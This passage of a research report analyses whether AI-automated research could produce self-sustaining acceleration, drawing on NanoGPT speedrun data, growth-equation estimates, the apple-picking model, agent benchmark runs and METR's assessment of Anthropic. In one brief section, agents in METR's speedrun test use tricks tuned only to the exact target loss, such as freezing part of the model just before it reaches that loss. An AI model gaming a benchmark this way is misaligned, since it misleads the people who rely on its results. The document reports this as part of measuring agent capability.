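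### Unseen failures and larger models

The list of records contains only successes. The two interviewed contestants could describe their own failures, but nobody knows how many people tried for weeks and submitted nothing. Ten of the 38 contestants account for 90% of the speedup, so METR thinks it unlikely that the count is missing many productive people. It could still be missing unproductive ones, and if they became more numerous as the easy gains disappeared, the true effort needed for each 1% speedup rose over time and β is higher than it appears.

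A method that works on 124 million parameters may also do little for a model a thousand times larger. Jordan and colleagues agree that some speedrun techniques probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the model. To test the rest, they applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 to train instead of the $576 that Karpathy's version needed. This was a 2.5-fold saving, compared with about 3.5-fold on the small model at the time. Most of the gain therefore remained when the model was twelve times larger, though the large-model comparison uses a benchmark score and the small-model comparison uses loss.

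More recent evidence at the same scale comes from nanochat, Karpathy's training project. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many improvements to nanochat came from the speedrun. With them, Karpathy could train a model that outperformed the original GPT-2 for about $73. GPT-2 cost around $43,000 to train in 2019, although cheaper chips account for part of the saving.

Neither result extends to the far larger models that AI companies sell. The contest also gives contestants no reason to look for improvements that help larger models more. Brunborg's hints, the speedrun's biggest single gain, may help a large model much less, because it has already memorized many of the phrases that a small one has to look up.

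## Which data could tell the candidate curves apart

The speedrun totals fit both a constant effort per 1% gain and a power law, because the two curves share their start and end points. Even more curves fit the records of AI research as a whole, because effort and efficiency are harder to measure across the whole field. The choice of curve matters far more for forecasting what a large increase in effort would achieve than for describing past progress.

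### Three curves with nearly the same record

Suppose cumulative effort rises from 1 unit to 8, and efficiency rises from 1 to about 8. Three of the candidate curves could produce this record:

- Power law: A = E, so r is one.
- Ceiling: A = 100E / (E + 99), which never exceeds 100. This formula levels off more gradually than the one for oil.
- Logarithmic: A = 1 + (7/3) × log₂(E).

| Cumulative effort | Power law | Ceiling | Logarithmic |
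|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 91 | 24 |

A measurement from the middle of the record would not reveal a ceiling, because the ceiling curve is only 7% below the power law after 8 units of effort. The gap grows to 91% after 1,024 units. The logarithmic curve is easier to rule out because it is 67% above the power law at 2 units, so one good measurement from the middle would be enough.

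Current measures of AI progress are too rough to detect either gap. The 95% range for pretraining progress is 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, which over three years becomes 6-fold to 250-fold. If a measure overstates the logarithm of every gain by the same percentage, r comes out too high, but a power law still looks like a power law. Errors that vary from year to year, such as those caused by switching to a new benchmark halfway through, are a bigger problem because they can hide a real bend in the line or create a false one.

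Waiting for more data would help show whether there is a ceiling. The ceiling curve falls to half the power law when cumulative effort reaches 101 units. If effort grows 3.2-fold a year, going from 8 units to 101 takes just over two years. But a ceiling of 10,000 would take four years longer to show up, and nobody knows how high the ceiling is, if there is one.

### Why steady growth reveals only r

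The growth equation has a similar problem. If effort and efficiency have both doubled every year, then r is one, but the data would fit equally well whether λ and β are both one or both one half.

The candidate curves diverge only when effort stops growing at its usual rate. If the field freezes effort at the current level, efficiency five years later will be 4.5 times as high with both exponents at one, and 7.5 times as high with both at one half. Because r is the same in both cases, a forecaster can't predict which will happen from r alone.

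*Estimating Idea Production* calculates how much data it takes to estimate the exponents separately. The equation has three unknowns: λ, β and the constant δ. Two measurements of efficiency, with a record of the effort in between, give one equation relating these unknowns. Finding all three therefore takes at least four measurements, and at least one more to allow for random variation. Most studies of AI software report a single average growth rate, which is equivalent to two measurements.

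More measurements add little if effort and efficiency rise together. If the correlation between their logarithms is ρ, then n observations estimate the separate exponents only about as precisely as n × (1 − ρ²) observations in which the two are uncorrelated. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy, ρ is 0.974, so 66 years of data are equivalent to only about three such observations. Getting the equivalent of 20 would take about 390 years of data.

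In the survey's results for computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, and the interval for β from 0.22 to 4.1. The interval for r is much narrower, from 0.82 to 2.4, because a high λ with a high β fits about as well as a low λ with a low β. Even this interval depends on the growth equation being correct, and a field approaching a ceiling could have had the same average growth rate.

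Computer chess is more informative than a long record of smoothly changing effort because the amount of testing went up and down while efficiency kept rising. The survey's team fitted one model that used testing effort and one that ignored it to the first 80% of the Stockfish data. The remaining 20% was about 16 times as likely under the model that used effort as under the other. This is modest support for the effort model, and the team chose the 80% cut so that the sudden improvement of 2020 fell in the first part.

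The model can treat luck as separate for each unit of effort or as shared by everyone working at the same time. The two formulas look almost the same, but the survey found that the choice between them substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

### Records that mislead

A long, uneven record can still lead to the wrong answer if effort depends on how well projects are going. Companies assign people and chips to projects that look promising. If those projects would have succeeded anyway, estimates from the record will overstate how much the extra effort helped. They will understate it if managers instead send extra staff to projects that are stuck.

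Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes effort but affects progress only through effort. *Estimating Idea Production* looked for an instrument for chess and found none that was both well documented and convincing.

Borrowed ideas can hide depletion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, came to language models largely from computer vision. Suppose outside ideas double a company's efficiency every two years while its own staff stays the same size and discovers nothing. The company's record would show the same constant percentage growth as field Q. Ho and Whitfill add that outside inventions may be less useful than they look, because it isn't clear they work at the scale of the largest models.

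New hardware can have the same effect. If Davidson is right that each increase in computing power gave researchers new easy discoveries, AI research may have used up one set of these after another without any slowdown appearing in the data.

The mix of inputs has also changed. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued that the ratio of labour to compute has varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck, so research can't strictly require the two in fixed proportions. The post's author found this a compelling objection to the simple model, but less so if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because the number of those may not have risen much.

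### Where depletion and creative work differ

A slowdown in AI progress would fit the comparisons with both resource extraction and creative work, so it wouldn't show which is more accurate. Better tests are whether earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones, and whether parallel teams hinder each other more as the field ages.

Suppose ten teams each pick an idea at random from those that remain. If 1,000 ideas are left, adding ten more teams almost doubles the number of different ideas they test. If only ten are left, adding them raises the number by just 35%, because many teams pick the same ones. λ should therefore fall over time in a field that is using up its ideas, and hold steady or rise in one where each discovery opens new directions.

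### Allocating staff and compute at random

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to randomise both labour and experiment compute. A simple version would divide teams into four groups: one with normal resources, one with twice the staff, one with twice the compute, and one with double both. Random assignment would keep the extra resources from going disproportionately to promising projects.

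A forecaster could measure λ from the group with twice as much of both, then divide it by r from the historical record to get β. If r is one and λ is one half, β is also one half.

Such a trial would be expensive because a company would have to take people and chips away from the work it considers most valuable. It would also need many teams, since a few lucky discoveries could otherwise decide the result. Doubling an input would also provide little evidence about whether labour can replace compute. The table uses the standard formula with compute fixed and weighted at two-thirds.

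| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with twice the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 1.30 times | 16 times |

A company that doubled its staff would have to measure progress to within a few per cent to tell these values apart. With 100 times the labour, the differences would be obvious. Nobody can hire that many researchers for a trial, but AI agents could supply the labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using them as a cheaper substitute for people.

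*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is pessimistic about experiments with AI agents in the next year or two, because the agents probably can't yet do every part of the research. Their returns would then diminish because they lack some skills, even if a more complete system would keep making progress. A flat result would therefore be poor evidence that ideas are running out.

Companies could test whether AI research is more like resource extraction or creative work by repeating the trial every year. If research is depleting the available ideas, doubling both inputs should increase progress by less each time. If discoveries open new directions, the increase should stay the same or grow.

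Experimenters could also give some teams an old training recipe and others the current one. If the easy improvements are being used up, the teams with the old recipe should make much larger percentage gains. If earlier discoveries supply useful parts and tools, both groups should make similar gains. Larger gains from the old recipe would be weaker evidence for the first view than similar gains would be for the second, since a low record is easier to beat. The teams with the old recipe also couldn't know about the later discoveries, which rules out most experienced researchers and any AI model trained on text about them.

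### Asking managers

The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues list is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

Suppose the answers are 20% and 40% for the separate gains and 70% for the joint gain. The joint gain implies a λ of about 0.77, since 2^0.77 is about 1.7. Multiplying the separate gains gives 1.2 × 1.4, or 1.68, which is close to the joint factor of 1.7 and would suggest that σ is close to one. A joint gain well above the product would mean that each input is much more useful when the other grows too.

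Managers may be wrong, and estimates based on spending shares rely on the same beliefs, so the survey is not an independent check on those estimates. But it costs so little that companies could repeat it every few months. If managers see their field running out of ideas, the joint answer should fall from one survey to the next, whereas in cumulative creative work it should not fall. It would also help to ask how much work another gain as large as last year's would take.

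### Sudden changes in hiring or compute

Sometimes effort changes for reasons unrelated to research. For example, a new data centre might open six months late because it has no grid connection, or a company might freeze hiring after a lawsuit. Such events are the closest thing to an instrumental variable that AI research is likely to offer.

The immediate response reveals λ. How progress changes afterwards, with effort held at the new level, reveals β.

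The period after a temporary burst of effort is the most informative. If the burst only sped up discoveries from a limited stock, progress should then be slower than it was before the burst. If later work builds on the new discoveries, the same staff should progress at least as fast as before, despite starting from a higher level.

In practice, the response may take months to appear, and a yearly measure of efficiency would miss it. Extra compute is also a problem if the company uses some of it to train larger models, because the standard method can count gains from scale as gains from new discoveries. A change that affects only the staff, or only the compute for experiments, would be easier to interpret. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute going to coding agents is such a change, but outsiders would need monthly efficiency figures to learn anything from it.

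### Testing algorithms at several scales

Ho and Whitfill want to know how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms at perhaps five sizes, each using ten times as much compute as the last. This would separate progress that depends on scale from the rest.

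The largest of the five sizes accounts for 90% of the compute. Omitting it cuts the cost tenfold but removes the scale that forecasters care about most. Only a few companies can afford a test at the frontier.

Researchers could repeat the test each year to check whether new hardware has been hiding depletion. If it has, gains at any one scale should shrink over the years, and large gains should appear only at scales nobody had reached before. If ideas build on each other, gains should continue at the old scales too. But gains at the old scales could also slow for lack of effort, so researchers would have to record how much work went into each scale.

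Ho and Whitfill also propose experiments to measure how much progress comes from data. Patel and Han have since run one such experiment on small models and found that data contributed more than model design. The next question is whether gains from data are shrinking, as we would expect if developers are only choosing better pages from the same archive. But Ho and Whitfill point out that AI systems could filter text, check answers and write more varied problems, so even progress that comes mostly from data could lead to further progress.

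One reader of the post thought that existing machine learning research probably already covers the proposed data, and would rather study what stops AI systems from doing real research tasks. Studying those obstacles would help predict when AI can do research, but not how much progress that research would bring.

### Logging every attempt on a fixed task

A public contest can provide many measurements on the same task at low cost. METR (2026) considers such contests especially useful when the task resembles real AI research and many people have contributed over a long period. The speedrun meets both conditions, but the finding that β is near zero would be much easier to trust if contestants had logged their hours and failed attempts.

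AI agents make this kind of logging easier. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest in which they could change mainly the optimiser and its settings. They ran about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 Nvidia H200 chip-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

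A complete log of attempts would allow a simple test based on when new records occur. The first row below follows from the formula for independent draws, and the other two use invented totals to show how the pattern would differ.

| How the search works | Records in the first 5,000 attempts | Records in the next 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, each aiming to beat the best | 9.1 | 0.7 |
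| Depletion: 40 possible improvements that can be combined, half of them found in the first 5,000 attempts | 20 | 10 |
| Cumulative creative work: finds lead to new ones at a steady rate | 20 | 20 |

The size of each gain matters as well as the number of gains, as it did for oil fields on the Chautauqua platform. Training results also vary by chance, so someone would have to repeat the best runs to rule out records set by luck. A log of successes alone would be useless because the test depends on how many attempts failed between them.

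### What laboratories could publish

Companies could also publish much better data without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like AI companies to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes an overlapping set of measures and considers how practical and commercially sensitive each one is.

| Data | What it would help measure | Main difficulty |
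|---|---|---|
| Training compute and test results for models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Companies that are behind may not want to show it |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in research labour, without sales or product staff | Details of pay and performance are sensitive |
| Compute spent on experiments, final training runs and AI agents | Growth in experiment compute and AI labour | Companies need a system for classifying each use |
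| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in total effort, as a check on the other figures | Each company would have to build its own index |
| Efficiency at several scales | How much progress depends on larger training runs | Large runs are expensive |

Efficiency data is the most urgent, since efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about self-sustaining acceleration in Tadepalli's model. Chan and colleagues rate efficiency figures as moderately to highly feasible and not very sensitive. They warn that such figures can miss a limit on performance, since the cost of reaching 50% on a benchmark might fall every year while the best possible score stays at 75%. Companies should therefore publish the best scores as well as the cost of reaching fixed scores.

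Figures on AI labour matter too, because it is the input that is changing fastest and companies publish almost nothing about it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies but hide much of the variation needed to separate λ from β. If one company freezes hiring while another doubles its staff, the total may hardly change. An outside body with monthly figures for each company could compare the two and publish its estimates without revealing either company's numbers.

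## Returns when AI systems do the research

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans experiments, writes code and acts on the results with little human help. A company can run as many copies of an agent as its chips allow. More copies do more work, but they don't make the model more capable, so some improvements may be too hard for any number of copies to find.

### Apples on the lower branches

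Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. Each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm. People can eventually find all of them, while agents can find only a share, s. If a company spends x on people and y on agents, the share of improvements that nobody has found yet is:

remaining = s × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − s) × e^(−px)

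Here p and q measure how quickly people and agents find the improvements within their reach. The part of the formula before the plus sign covers improvements that both can find, and the part after it covers those that only people can find. The formula applies the depletion law for oil to two stocks of improvements, one of which agents can't reach.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and agents can reach 40 of them. With $1,000, people find about 10% of the improvements that remain. For the same money, agents work five times as fast on the ones they can reach (p is 0.1 and q is 0.5 per $1,000).

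| Total spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 16 |
| $2,000 | 18 | 25 |
| $4,400 | 36 | 36 |
| $8,800 | 59 | 40 |
| $20,000 | 86 | 40 |

After $4,400 of spending, agents have found as many improvements as people would have for the same money. Spending another $4,400 on agents finds only four more improvements, compared with 23 more if it is spent on people. Doubling the number of agents can therefore help much less than doubling the number of people, even when one agent is as good as one person.

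The cheapest plan is to start with agents and switch to people well before the agents run out of things to find. In this example, the company should switch after spending about $2,000, when another dollar would yield as much spent on people as on agents. After that, each $1,000 spent on people yields about 10% of what is left, the same as it would have without agents, so the agents give the company a head start but don't make its researchers faster.

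A stronger AI model raises s. If it can reach 60 improvements instead of 40, agents have up to 20 new ones to find, and progress jumps again. Cunningham and Shetty expect these jumps to blur together in practice, because new AI models come out often and people also use AI to speed up their own work. Human discoveries can also give agents new things to improve, an effect that Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out. If this happens often, research is closer to cumulative creative work, and agents would stall less.

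Agents were already making modest improvements to well-studied algorithms by early 2026. One of Karpathy's agents tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking. On AlgoTune, a test of making programs faster, one agent achieved a 142-fold speedup simply by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematics library. Cunningham and Shetty give two rough estimates of what agents could contribute to such problems in March 2026, equal to a week and a month of professional work.

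### What $10,000 of agent work achieved

METR measures an agent's ability by the point where the two curves cross. This point, called the agent's expenditure horizon, is the budget at which the agent improves an algorithm as much as people would for the same money. In the example above, it is $4,400. A related measure is how much money the agent saves before it is worth switching back to people. In the example, agents do $2,900 worth of human work for about $2,000, saving about $900.

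METR ran six models on the NanoGPT speedrun to measure the horizon in practice. The models started from record 78, set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for its experiments. METR then re-ran the promising versions at least 40 times, because lucky runs can look like improvements.

Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no real improvements, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. METR estimates that each 1% cut costs $2,500 when people do the work, so people would have cut it by about 4% for $10,000.

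The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The rest included tricks that worked only for the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that loss. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. But it also found a faster way of loading the training text, which the maintainer called the "coolest one".

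These runs may understate what the agents could do on an untouched problem, since record 78 already included some agent-made improvements. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost, probably because the agents had constant access to so many chips. METR expects a better setup to lower the cost without raising the largest gain by much.

The horizons are much less certain than the gains because they depend on what the same gain would cost in human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

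The results fit the apple-picking model only loosely. The better agents' gains rose by similar amounts with each doubling of spending, well into the thousands of dollars. This logarithmic curve shows diminishing returns but no clear limit on what the agents can achieve.

### Newer models reach further

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models, most of them newer, on the version of the contest that is mainly about the optimiser. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600.

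| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

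Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day, then slowed to about 37 a day, saving another 284 over the next 7.7 days. It closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test. This supports the prediction that stronger models find improvements that weaker ones miss.

The ranking is rough because the runs differed in length and the table gives only each model's best result. Some models may also have memorized published solutions. When METR started earlier runs from a 2024 record, models used improvements that contestants had published after that record. The scores can't be compared with METR's 1–1.5% because this version of the contest counts steps instead of seconds.

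The human record was 2,990 steps when one of Prime Intellect's earlier agents beat it. Contestants have since cut it to 2,600, possibly with help from AI. None of the 18 models has matched that, so agents are behind the human record again.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) show that AI generally beats a person given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, though it still fails at most complex debugging problems. Fable 5 fell short of the speedrun record, but that record is harder to beat than one skilled person because many people have improved it in turn.

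### A thousand copies of one researcher

Thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so they may have the same ideas and blind spots. The growth equation leaves this out because it counts only the amount of research. Tadepalli points out that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

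Suppose a model can generate 100 plausible ideas, and each copy tests one of them at random. A hundred copies test about 63 different ideas, and a thousand copies test all 100. Ten times as many copies test only about 60% more ideas, which corresponds to a duplication exponent λ of about 0.2. Copies beyond the first thousand test no new ideas, even if people could think of many others.

GPT-5.5's 650 similar versions of the speedrun program show how narrow a single agent's search can be. Extra copies that search the same way would waste much of their effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite mixed evidence on the quality of AI research ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), in *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, found that AI-generated ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, found weaknesses in how LLMs choose ideas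 and carry them out.

A company can reduce the overlap by giving each copy a different assignment or by using several models. Poor judgement is harder to fix this way if every copy shares it, but better models may have better judgement. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

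### When progress sustains itself

If AI systems can do all of the research, each gain in efficiency adds to the workforce that finds the next one. The growth equation shows when this leads to acceleration:

percentage growth in A = δ × R^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort R is then proportional to A, so we can replace R with c × A, where c is a constant:

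percentage growth in A = δ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if r = λ/β is greater than one.

In an example from Forethought, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, but the next doubling takes 50% more papers than the last. The doublings therefore take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. The total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. In reality, progress would hit a physical limit before then.

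The table is based on the assumptions that the first doubling takes a month and that parallel workers never duplicate each other's work. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 54 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months |

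Barely passing the threshold makes little difference at first. With an r of 1.07, a thousandfold gain takes eight months instead of ten, and the acceleration would be hard to notice in the first few doublings. Progress can also be fast below the threshold. With an r of 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first year.

For a given r, duplication makes the acceleration gentler but doesn't change the threshold. If r is 2, for example, λ could be 1 and β 0.5, or λ could be 0.4 and β 0.2. Each doubling takes 29% less time than the last in the first case, but only 13% less in the second. So forecasters couldn't work out how quickly progress would accelerate from r alone, even if they knew it precisely.

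The threshold for r is higher if AI labour can't make up for a shortage of experiments. If labour has a weight of one-third in research effort and experiment compute stays fixed, r has to exceed three instead of one.

Cunningham and Shetty reach a similar condition in a version of their model in which agents improve their own successors. Suppose agents find 10 improvements, which let the next model find 12 more. Those 12 lead to another 14.4, and progress accelerates. If the first 10 lead to only 8 more, the next step adds 6.4, and the total never exceeds 50. The outcome depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. Progress could therefore accelerate for several generations and then stall when agents come to a stretch with few improvements.

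### Tadepalli's two conditions

For now, people do part of the research. Tadepalli derives two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration in this situation. Efficiency must rise quickly enough to enlarge the AI workforce, and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, must rise quickly enough that the tasks left to people don't slow down the rest.

If capability lags, the tasks humans still do become a bottleneck. In Tadepalli's main calibration, where tasks are fairly poor substitutes for each other, unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity at most about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks. If it can do 90%, the limit is more than 360-fold. If efficiency lags instead, automating more tasks only divides the same number of AI workers among more tasks.

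Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07. To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Given the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons, this means each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the horizon growth that came from more training compute, Tadepalli gets a capability return of 3.45.

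Because all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of cases, the capability condition alone in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability that progress will become self-sustaining. It is more useful to see how much the result depends on efficiency growth. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%.

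This also means that faster progress on long tasks changes the result very little. Tadepalli assumed that the time horizon doubles every 131 days. If it instead doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days), as METR reported in November 2026, the capability return rises from 3.45 to about 4.1. Both values are far above the threshold, so efficiency remains the more likely obstacle.

The model leaves out experiment compute, which could be the main bottleneck. People always do some of the tasks in the model, so it can't describe fully automated research. If AI became better than any person at choosing what to research, the model would treat this only as an efficiency gain, so it leaves out the acceleration that better judgement could cause.

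### How much each better model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done each time its AI improves. They multiply three numbers to get the strength of the feedback loop:

strength = r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of efficiency growth)

They take r as about one and estimate that efficiency growth of one log point, or about 2.7-fold, raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. The loop sustains itself if its strength is above one, which requires each one-point gain in the index to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. A one-point gain is, for example, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

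To estimate how much models help, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points lower and came out in February 2025 with an early coding agent. Evidence from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but in a later survey Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider even 9% too high, because people probably overestimate their own gains.

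But the comparison depends heavily on r. With the r of 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, just below the survey's 9%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

Another way to estimate the effect uses spending instead of surveys. If managers spend money where it brings the most progress, the rise in research effort per index point equals the share of research spending that goes to AI labour, multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put that value at 0.15 to 0.3, based on older studies. To reach 15%, AI labour would have to take up at least half of all research spending. If experiments continue to take two-thirds of the budget, even replacing every researcher with AI would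 not be enough when r is one, so the need for experiments matters as much as the agents' skill.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose a model's computation is split equally between two steps, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminate all the computation in that step, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause growth spurts, with rapid gains until the step that improves more slowly accounts for most of the computation. AI systems could also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at work that is harder to measure, so efficiency gains would accelerate but wider economic growth might not.

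### Feedback through chips and revenue

The calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed. In practice, better AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data used to produce still better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model that includes this economic feedback as well as links between fields of research. For example, AI could help engineers design better chips, which would then run more AI researchers.

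Cunningham and colleagues apply this approach to AI companies. Under their assumptions, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress sustains itself if the total is above one. With an r of one and a 9% rise in research effort per index point, the loop through better algorithms has a strength of about 0.6. Suppose higher revenue adds 0.3 by paying for training compute and data, and 0.2 by paying for experiments and AI labour. The total is then about 1.1, enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though no single loop is strong enough alone. The 0.3 and 0.2 are illustrative, because nobody has measured these effects well.

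These loops are slower than software improvements because companies have to build data centres and buy chips. Political resistance can also hold them back. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But companies don't have to wait for AI to raise the output of the whole economy to fund this investment. Revenue at a typical AI company has grown about threefold a year, and investors provide even more money because they expect further growth.

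Economic feedback also makes it harder to estimate the returns to research from historical data. If better algorithms bring in money for more chips, and the chips produce better models, a forecaster could easily credit the algorithms with all the gain. A company whose progress depends on buying more hardware doesn't meet the definition of self-sustaining acceleration used here, even if its own revenue pays for the hardware.

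### Evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace.

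METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. One estimate for the public index suggests that algorithms accounted for 52% of its earlier growth. If the same was true for Anthropic, and the contribution of training compute stayed the same, algorithmic progress must have sped up about 2.7-fold to make the total 1.9 times as fast. This is only a rough calculation, since Anthropic's share may be different.

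Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates are right, large personal gains are compatible with a modest gain for the company, because a 12-fold gain in labour productivity would raise total research effort only about 2.3-fold if labour has a weight of one-third and the number of experiments stays the same.

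A doubling of research effort would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 index points higher than the older one. This assumes that the polls are accurate and that the doubling applies to all research effort, including experiments.

METR's estimate warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the overall improvement, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following year, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

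Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic's public version omits most of what METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that this makes the work harder to verify, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others move faster. In the same statement, included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This fits the apple-picking model, in which people still have to find the improvements that agents can't reach.

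Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later concluded that the public version of the report understated the speedup, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Even a confirmed doubling of the pace wouldn't mean that progress sustains itself. If AI doubles research effort once and better models then add nothing more, progress speeds up, but if r is below one it slows again unless the company keeps adding people or chips. The definition requires the pace to keep rising with human staff and hardware held constant, and Anthropic held neither constant.

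Conversely, AI could be contributing a lot to a company's research even if the pace of progress there is steady. If λ and β are both one, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep growth constant. AI could supply all of that extra effort, in which case growth would slow without it.
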